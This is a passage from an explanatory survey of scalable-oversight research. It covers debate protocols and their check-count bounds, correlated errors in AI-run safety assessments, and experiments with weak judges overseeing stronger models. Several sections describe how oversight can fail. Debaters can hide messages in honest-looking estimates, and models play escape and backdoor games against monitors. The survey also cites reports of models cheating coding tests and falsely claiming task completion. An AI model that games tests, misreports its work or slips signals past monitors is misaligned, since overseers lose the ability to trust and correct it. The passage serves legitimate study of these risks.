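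If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption and she is wrong about one of them, there is no majority. Checking one of the 50 at random has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error, and Bob can be certain only after checking them all. Both arguments involve the same number of papers, but the second needs far more checking because it has no margin for error.

Li and colleagues turn this into a rule. Before the debate, the developers set a limit on how sensitive a conclusion may be to errors. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. She loses if the aggregation rule does not turn these answers into the conclusion she stated. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors, and she also loses if this sensitivity exceeds the limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice must then split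 that subclaim. At the bottom of the tree, the human judge answers the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, and never has to find an error or estimate how likely one is. This removes the advantage of obfuscation, since a random pick works just as well when nobody knows where the error is.

The guarantees are also stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. Following the rules honestly is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is each one's best choice whatever the other does. Bob therefore doesn't need to adapt his strategy to Alice's, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. The protocol also applies to each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only that the AIs will be right on all but a small fraction of questions.

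An honest Alice still loses when the papers are almost evenly split. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, she cannot say so without exceeding the limit. If she falsely says that only 33 support it, her answer passes the sensitivity test, and one random check has only a 17 in 66 chance of exposing her. In a single run, the lie is therefore more likely to win than the truth. If the developers repeat the debate and reject any answer that loses even once, the lie will almost certainly fail too, leaving them with no answer instead of a wrong one.

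The judge must also understand more than the final subclaim. Everyone must agree on the aggregation rule in advance, and a person must be able to verify that each proposed split follows it. Random checks on the papers do not help someone who cannot tell whether a majority of papers is a sensible test of a statistical assumption.

### How easily errors overturn a conclusion

Li and colleagues use a measure called *fractional block sensitivity*, which is the ρ in the revised prover-estimator proof. A *sensitive block* is any set of Alice's answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. If 66 of 99 papers are in favour, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block. If only 50 are in favour, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself.

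To find ρ, give each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the weights is ρ. In symbols, if subclaim i has weight tᵢ, then

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where the sum of tᵢ over every sensitive block is at least 1.

For 66 papers, the best weight is 1/17 each, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use the fractions directly. If Alice lies about the majority, the papers she named must include false ones amounting to at least a sixth of all the papers. She named two thirds of all the papers, so a random check of one she named has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false one, which gives a ρ of 4. For 50 papers, each must have a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

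Bob also uses the weights to choose what to check, picking each subclaim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the answers she got wrong must form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes the conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

An equivalent definition of ρ gives a weight to each sensitive block instead, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The largest possible total for all the blocks is again ρ. A high ρ means that there are many ways to overturn the conclusion without making any one subclaim look suspicious. A lying estimator can use this to spread an error across subclaims. If 66 papers are in favour, he can deny the majority only by giving each paper a 26 per cent chance of being false, which is easy to expose, but if 50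 are in favour, 2 per cent is enough.

In the same example, ρ falls quickly as the majority grows. It is 50 when 50 papers are in favour, about 9 with 55, about 4 with 66 and about 2 with all 99. If every subclaim must be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so a random check is no better than picking blindly from a list with one error in it.

The value of ρ also depends on which answer Alice gives. Suppose that a design is unsafe if any one of 100 parts is faulty. If she says it is unsafe and names a faulty part, ρ is 1, because checking that part is enough to confirm her answer. If she says it is safe, ρ is 100, because every part must be checked.

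### Several levels of splitting

A published paper is usually too much for a judge to assess at once, so Alice has to split it further. At each level, if a claim is false, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The number of runs needed to catch a lie therefore grows in proportion to ρ^d.

If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, ρ^d is 1,024. The full tree, with 99 subclaims at every split, would have 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, leaves. If the claims at every level were as finely balanced as 50 papers out of 99, ρ would be 50 and ρ^d would be 312.5 million.

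After 1,024 runs, Bob has only about a 63 per cent chance of having caught a lie, and he needs about 4,700 runs to reach 99 per cent. Depth matters as much as sensitivity. With ten levels and a ρ of 4, ρ^d is just over a million.

The debaters can do most of this work. In each run, Alice has to answer 99 subclaims at each of five levels, 495 in all, and an honest Alice must know the right answer to every one. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human judge's questions to one, even for the full tree, but the AIs would then have to work through all 9.5 billion leaves. Lowering ρ therefore mainly saves the AIs' time.

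How much work the human judge has to do depends on whether the AIs can predict the judge's answers. If they can, they could in principle run the thousands of checks themselves and bring a question to the judge only when they disagree about it. Otherwise, every run ends with a question for the judge. At five minutes a question, 4,700 runs would take about 390 hours, which might be worthwhile for one very important decision but not for routine supervision. The calculation also assumes that the judge answers every question correctly.

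### A lower limit on the number of checks

Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no protocol can use substantially fewer checks than this one. If the best way of splitting a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every point in a tree of d levels, then any checker that is right with probability 1 − ε, whether the argument is true or false, must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For 99 per cent reliability with a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1,004 questions. The protocol needs about 4,700 runs for a similar result, or about 4.7 times the lower bound. As sensitivity and depth increase, both figures grow at the same rate.

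The proof compares a situation where Alice's argument is correct with one where some leaves are false, making the conclusion wrong. However the checker chooses its questions, it will rarely ask about some of the sets of leaves that could overturn the conclusion. If the false leaves form one of these rarely checked sets, the checker nearly always gets the same answers in both situations and gives the same verdict. With 100 questions in a tree where ρ^d is 1,024, its chances of accepting the correct argument and the false one can differ by less than ten percentage points.

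The checker in this proof is Bob and the judge working together. It can see the whole tree, choose each question after hearing the previous answers, and discuss the argument with Alice for as long as it likes. Better debating rules would not help, because the proof already gives the checker these advantages.

This result is the closest thing to a proven complexity threshold for oversight split into subtasks. The threshold depends on sensitivity (ρ) and depth (d), not directly on the size of the work. A budget of 10,000 questions covers ρ^d for up to six levels of splitting if ρ is 4, four levels if ρ is 10, and two if ρ is 50. Oversight doesn't suddenly fail at a particular depth, but each extra level multiplies the number of questions needed by ρ.

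The limit holds only if human judgement is treated as a black box, as it is in doubly-efficient debate. Older theorems avoid similar limits when the task has an exact mathematical definition. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could define human judgement this exactly, since that would mean more or less reading the code that implements it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about people would be enough to avoid the limit.

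The leaves must also be separate questions. If they were all the same question repeated in different places, one answer would settle the whole tree. In the proof, Bob also has no knowledge of his own about where the error is. An opponent who can solve the same problems as Alice might find the error faster, but nobody has designed a protocol that uses this ability for every kind of argument.

### Which arguments are stable

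Reviews of scientific evidence are among the best candidates. Researchers who combine the results of many studies often repeat the analysis, leaving out one study at a time, to see whether the conclusion depends on any single study. An argument that passes this test by a wide margin has a low ρ. So does a historical claim that many unconnected documents support, or a medical finding that trials, animal studies and population data all support.

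Proofs are the clearest case where random checking doesn't help. A proof of 1,000 steps, split into tens at three levels, has a ρ of 10 and a ρ^d of 1,000, so random checking saves no work compared with reading every step. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes extended the point to any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a chain of reasoning in which every step must be correct. The claim that a program contains no security hole has the same structure.

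Li and colleagues think it is natural to exclude such arguments. In their view, people should distrust any conclusion that rests on many uncertain human judgements and would change if one of them changed. This is good advice about evidence, but some true conclusions are fragile. For example, a bridge may be safe only if all its main cables are sound, and engineers cannot make the claim that it is safe more robust by finding more arguments for it. They can only inspect the cables or build a bridge that would survive losing one.

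Barnes thought that stability and compactness trade off, so a fragile argument can be acceptable if it is short. In her view, the important thing is how quickly the judge gains evidence about which debater is lying.

Many real arguments are robust at one level and fragile at another. For example, two thirds of the papers in a field may support a claim, which gives a ρ of about 4 at the top of the tree. But each paper may be correct only if 20 separate steps in its analysis are all right, which gives a ρ of 20 at the next level. Sensitivities multiply, so the whole argument needs on the scale of 80 checks. This is far fewer than the 1,980 steps in the full tree, but 20 times the number needed for the top level alone.

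An AI may sometimes be right about something without having a stable argument for it. Barnes mentioned an example from Christiano, in which a model learns to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translated sentence. The model may translate a sentence correctly but be unable to support its translation with a compact set of independent reasons. Barnes thought such cases might be relatively rare.

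Pfau proposed a way to find out how common they are. Two debaters read a textbook proof that the judge does not see, and argue over whether it uses a particular theorem. The dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics does not settle the dispute. The honest debater has to explain why one proof is more natural than the other, and Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

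## Parts that need judgement and errors that are linked

The formula for the number of checks assumes that the judge answers every leaf correctly and that everybody agrees on how to combine the answers. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that neither assumption holds for research into whether the next AI is safe, a job that developers increasingly want to give to AI.

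### An assessment that has to be right the first time

In the plan they examine, people use today's AI agents to study the next, more capable agent, and the agents take over more of the research with each generation. The research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

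Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents doing the research are not scheming and nobody sabotages the work, the research could look convincing, pass extensive human checks and still be wrong.

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria for success, though people may still be good at judging it. For example, almost anyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, but nobody can fully specify what makes the photograph show one. A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

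Safety research contains many tasks that need judgement because developers cannot give a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Instead, they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models trained to misbehave, and then have to judge what the results imply about the real system.

Scientists have often judged such questions badly. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to give it up. Later work exposed that mistake, but if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers might release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. This part of the argument is weaker for ordinary work, because a shop that misjudges an AI's plan for its stock will soon see the sales figures and can try again.

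### Leaves on which experts disagree

Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions would produce some that are clear, such as whether a program ran the intended test. Others would still be vague, such as how much a given experiment matters. Experts may disagree on that question, and misjudging it could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling assume that one person can answer each of the smallest questions clearly and correctly.

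Even tasks that look clear-cut can require judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another AI has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the AI did. A person who checks only that the search ran correctly has not checked these decisions.

Bowkis and colleagues' condition for useful splitting is that each part is easier to judge than the whole, which leaves out the number of parts. Suppose an expert judges whole assessments correctly 70 per cent of the time and single parts correctly 95 per cent of the time. If an assessment has ten parts, all ten judgements must be right and the errors are independent, the expert gets the whole right only 60 per cent of the time. To match the original 70 per cent, the expert would need to judge each part correctly about 96.5 per cent of the time. A stable argument could tolerate more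 mistakes.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Judging every part correctly would still not be enough, because errors in different parts can be linked. Suppose ten studies each report that a new AI is not scheming, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion (0.1^10). If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and have no other weakness, that chance is one in ten.

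A reviewer who looks at one study at a time cannot tell these cases apart. Even a perfect reviewer would write down "10 per cent" ten times in both. The cases differ in how the studies are related, and nobody will examine that unless the split includes it as a separate question.

Even a small shared weakness matters. If the common assumption has a 1 per cent chance of being false and the studies' other risks are independent, all ten mislead about once in 100 cases, which is 100 million times as often as if they were fully independent. Ten more studies based on the same assumption would hardly change the 1-in-100 rate.

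In Bowkis and colleagues' version, ten papers all assume that one framework for understanding how AI agents behave is correct. Errors can also be linked because the agents share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), human reviewers share biases, or a whole field uses the same methods. Some of these links are obvious, but others may be unknown or appear suddenly. If the new AI learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside would become unreliable at once.

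Comparing studies in pairs can miss links between their errors. If three tests are each wrong half the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in one case out of eight. But if only the first two are independent, and the third is wrong exactly when those two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together in one case out of four, even though the errors of any two tests still look unrelated.

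Debate usually treats a claim as a deduction from its subclaims, which makes the answers easy to combine. In a safety assessment, each part produces a probability, and how to combine these probabilities correctly depends on how they are linked. Bowkis and colleagues therefore consider existing protocols unsuitable for evaluating these assessments. Prover-estimator debate does let the second AI say that one subclaim is less likely if another is true, but this helps only with links that the AI knows about. The later protocol with random checks requires everyone to agree beforehand on the aggregation rule, which is the difficult part of a safety assessment.

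Relying on fewer papers would leave fewer links to work out. An agent could choose the most important papers or condense the research for reviewers, but people would then have to trust the agent's choices. Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have a related tool called a Bayesian belief network, which maps how the probability of each claim depends on the others. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing such techniques, though a network can include only the links that somebody has thought of.

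### Reasons to expect hidden errors

Human research also contains bad judgements and shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot, but they base this mostly on argument rather than data.

Their main argument is that training an AI by rewarding work people approve of teaches it to avoid the errors people notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones people miss. Their argument is plausible wherever human feedback is flawed, but they do not measure how large the effect is.

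AI agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would not. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. This is easy to fix, but a reviewer may not think to look for it. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and future safety arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow. All of these are predictions.

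The paper cites figures on AI misbehaviour from the developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that errors are common on such tasks, but not that people have trouble finding them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

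### How often AI models make the same mistake

There is more data for their remaining reason, that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses in cases where the right choice was known. They made ten judges out of five small models by giving each model two different sets of instructions. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For n judges with an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is roughly

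n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

By this formula, the ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to nine judges from seven model families and finds that they are worth about two independent judges.

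Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues also found more correlation among stronger models, but their strong models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models from Google. Strong and weak models shared few errors, yet a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5 per cent of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong models alone. A panel of accurate judges can therefore be better than a more varied panel, even if the accurate judges share more errors.

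A majority vote can also do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Someone who saw only the votes could easily have mistaken a shared misconception for strong evidence.

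None of these comparisons includes people, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people at forecasting. Across forecasts of 568 events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. However, the human range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The result supports the prediction about AI research but doesn't test it, since forecasting an event is very different from writing a paper.

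### A judge who makes mistakes

The debate theorems in the previous two sections mostly treat the human judge as always right, or define the right answer as whatever people would say. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a judge who makes mistakes. In its model, a person questions one AI about a claim and checks the details it provides. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks pass.

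Each round has two error rates. One is q, the chance that a check passes a false claim even when the person carries it out correctly, because it happened to examine a part that was fine. The other is the chance that the person carries out the check incorrectly. If c is the chance that they do it correctly, a false claim passes the round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

Multiplying this over the rounds shows that more checks let fewer false claims through. But each check also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the AI always provides what the person needs, a true claim passes n rounds with probability at least cⁿ, which falls as n grows.

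A review can therefore be too short or too long. In one example, q is 20 per cent. The person does the first check correctly 98.5 per cent of the time, then becomes slightly less reliable each round. The review should accept at most 10 per cent of false claims and at least 80 per cent of true ones. The theory guarantees this for any length from 2 to 11 rounds.

For some tasks, no number of rounds gives a useful guarantee. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as not putting one speaker in two places at once, and the organiser checks one at random each round. If a single requirement is broken, q is 99 per cent. An organiser who carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly needs 332 passes to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5 per cent or less. The chance of doing 332 checks without a mistake is less than one in a quadrillion. Many mistakes would not make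 the organiser reject a good schedule, so the real chance of accepting one is higher, but the theory cannot guarantee it. To guarantee accepting 80 per cent of good schedules, the organiser could make only about one mistake in 1,300 checks. Going through the whole list once would take 100 checks instead of 332 and catch the broken requirement nine times in ten.

Zhang and colleagues also work out when several small checks are better than one large one. In their example, a person verifying the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) should accept at most 5 per cent of wrong products and at least 90 per cent of right ones. Redoing the whole multiplication exposes any error if done correctly, but they assume the person does so only 93.8 per cent of the time, so up to 6.2 per cent of wrong products could pass. Five smaller random checks that take the same total effort accept at most 3.3 per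 cent of wrong products and at least 91.1 per cent of right ones.

To meet both targets, the person must do each small check correctly about 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the single large one. The parts therefore have to be easy enough for the person to be more reliable on each of them than they would need to be on the whole, which is a stricter condition than the one in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. The advantage also depends on assumed numbers, because the full multiplication would meet both targets too if it were half as demanding as assumed.

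Nobody has tested whether people can carry out such checks this reliably. Measuring their average accuracy would not be enough, because the guarantee must hold even if the AI presents accurate information in a way that makes a check harder. Zhang and colleagues' theory covers a tired or careless person checking facts, but it excludes leaves on which experts disagree.

### A bias that every judge shares

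Asking more people does not correct a mistake that all of them make, as with the credulous judges in Ought's film experiment. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. If everyone in a field accepts a faulty statistical method, a judge from that field could check thousands of randomly chosen papers and approve the method every time.

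A debater can also exploit such a bias. Suppose judges find cheerfully worded claims more believable than gloomy ones. In prover-estimator debate, the prover writes the subclaims, so she can use cheerful wording for the ones she needs the judge to believe. If the estimator gives honest probabilities, the judge's final answer will contradict him. If he predicts the judge's biased answers instead, his estimates for the subclaims may be inconsistent with his estimate for the main claim, which would lose him points.

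A post by the UK's AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that we don't know which ones. Bob, who argues against Alice's claim, may replace the human answers to any set of questions up to that size. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on people being right about any particular small set of questions. The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

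The guarantee depends on which questions the fraction refers to. People might be wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally see, but debaters trained to win could steer most debates towards those questions. Developers can check which questions come up in debates, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

It is also unclear how to set the fraction. A commenter pointed out that nobody has the right answers to many of the questions that matter, so experiments cannot easily measure how often people are wrong. The respondent suggested that larger teams with more expertise and time could give more accurate answers for comparison. Developers could also raise the fraction until debate stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The respondent admitted that this "isn't amazing", because it sets the fraction by what is practical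 rather than what is safe.

The same commenter raised a more serious problem. The questions relevant to one debate may be a tiny share of all possible questions, so if Bob sees the topic before choosing which answers to replace, he could replace every answer that supports Alice. She would then lose even when she was right. In the post's more detailed version, Bob sees the topic first.

### True evidence that misleads

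A judge can answer every question correctly and still come away with a false impression. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this uses only accurate evidence. But the debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it selects evidence that suggests this. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but may also blame the maintenance crew without having examined the cause.

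This is possible because an AI can usually win a debate honestly in more than one way. Suppose it has to find one marked box in a long row, and several boxes are marked. Any marked box is a correct answer, so the AI can send a message through its choice, picking one from the left half for "yes" or the right half for "no".

Holland and colleagues analyse this in doubly-efficient debate, which tolerates small inaccuracies in Alice's probability estimate for each step. She can signal the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question by making all her estimates slightly too high for "yes" and slightly too low for "no". If the final result is not very sensitive to the human answers (K is 1), she can shift each estimate by almost 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, with little effect on her chance of winning. The signal adds up over the debate, and about 5.8 million steps at this limit would reveal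 most of the answer, ignoring constant factors that the theorem does not specify.

The theorem concerns how much information the transcript contains, not whether a person notices it or is misled by it. The bridge example illustrates how selective evidence might influence someone, but Holland and colleagues did not test it on people.

As a partial remedy, they let Bob challenge Alice's average error over many steps as well as her error in a single step. Averaging 10,000 steps can expose a constant bias about 100 times smaller than checking one step can. This takes more work from the judge and covers only the strategy they studied, in which Alice always shifts her estimates in the same direction. If she shifted them up and down in a pattern that depended on the hidden answer, the errors would average out, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message.

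## Tests of weaker judges overseeing stronger models

The theorems about debate depend on how reliable the judge is, which experiments can measure. Researchers cannot yet have people judge an AI whose work nobody understands, so they create a smaller gap in ability. A person or a weaker model judges an answer that a stronger model defends. The researchers already know the right answer, so they can count the judge's mistakes.

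Most of these studies compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The researchers usually assign the AI an answer, which is wrong about half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person hears from only one AI. If debate leads to no better verdicts than consultancy, the second AI does not help the judge. An AI may argue badly for an answer it would not have chosen, so some studies use *open consultancy*, in which the AI defends its own answer.

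### Four games and a widening gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had 14 language models play four games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to prevent it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third model judges.
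- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program that appears only with a particular input, and another model inspects the program.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from its developer, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates what happens.

Each model received two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as evader, on the Elo scale used in chess. An overseer with rating G beats an evader with rating H with probability

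1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer 100 points behind therefore wins 36 per cent of the time, one 200 points behind wins 24 per cent, and one 400 points behind wins 9 per cent.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once extra ability no longer helped. Skill at a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

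In two of the oversight games, Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped overseers but not evaders. In a third, Backdoor Code, it helped evaders more than overseers, because more capable models more often produced a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so its 51.7 per cent is only slightly better than chance.

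These figures already assume the best use of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in a game over evaders of the same general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's skill. Against an AI whose general ability is 400 points higher than the overseer's, a single step of oversight succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 58 per cent of the time, but three equal steps succeed only 56 per cent of the time, because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

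Nobody ran such a chain. The researchers played single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that a failure at one step does not make another more likely. The gap is also an extrapolation, since the 14 models spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. All of the models are now old. The estimates are best read as a demonstration of the method.

### People do better with two AIs than with one

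In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, all with three rounds and lasting about 11 minutes on average.

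Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With consultancy, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Consultants corrected many judges' mistakes but also talked many out of correct answers. When judges began with the wrong answer and the consultant defended the right one, 75 per cent ended up right. When they began with the right answer and the consultant defended the wrong one, only 49 per cent stayed right. Debate also made judges better at estimating how likely they were to be right.

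Debate had an advantage of 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the advantage was less than five points, which could be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people who were not experts in the topics. Each person read one exchange about a scientific or technical development, such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft, and chose between two statements before and after reading it. One pair concerned whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only been exploring whether they were possible. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns of at most 100 words each.

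Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy. The improvement with debate, from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92, is statistically significant, but people could plausibly have got 53 right by guessing. The debate group also started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

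Combining people's answers helped more than letting them discuss the debate. Carro and colleagues sorted the participants' existing answers into groups and counted them as votes weighted by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before debate to 65.3 per cent after it. People who discussed a debate with each other afterwards were no more accurate than before the discussion. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. Judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident.

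Both studies suggest that a person is safer hearing two opposing AIs than one. Judges in neither study came near the 90 per cent accuracy that OpenAI's team had wanted from its judges in the physics debates. People have done better when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which non-experts reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. But debate can help there just by showing the judge the relevant passage, which is easier than exposing a flaw in reasoning.

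### Models as judges

The two studies disagree about what debate does for judges that are models. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for every kind of judge they tried. GPT-4o judged 69.8 per cent of debates correctly, which was about as accurate as people were. It reached 78.5 per cent when the researchers gave it a persona with an age, a political stance and views on COVID-19, and the debaters knew about the persona. However, the judge was the same model as the debaters, so these results are poor evidence that a weaker model can oversee a stronger one.

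Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from eight models and found no consistent benefit from debate. Among models with no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the drop was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, no better than guessing.

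The paper's title overstates these results. Besides GPT-5.2, two other models improved significantly when the researchers first instructed them to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. Most of the larger models were also far more accurate than the people by the end, because they began with more knowledge. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. For example, a person who has never heard of mirror life learns about it from the debate, but a model that has read the same sources as the debaters learns little except that one of them disagrees with it.

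Going from three model judges to seven did not significantly change the accuracy of any panel. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent after discussion. Judges in the minority tended to give in, even when they were right. Discussion raised the accuracy of a panel of seven different models with different personas from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

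### A critic has to know more, and the judge has to check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a model judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The stronger model wrote a solution and defended it. In debate, another copy of that model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and arguing for its view. The weaker model saw the whole problem and the whole solution, and decided whether the solution was right. They compared debate with open consultancy, so no AI had to defend a solution that wasn't its own.

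Each judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Stronger model (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
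| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges and did nothing for the other two. For the first pair, the gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Where debate worked, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the more dangerous mistake in training because it rewards a model for bad work.

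According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited and failed for the other two. The smaller gpt-oss model, for example, did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed from consultancy, but this fell to between 16 and 31 per cent once a critic had spoken. The judge had started summarising the two sides' claims instead of working out who was right. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment cannot show which matters more, and Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

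Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. For the pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. The two sides kept arguing about the whole solution, whereas in the theory later rounds narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it.

### Training against a weaker judge

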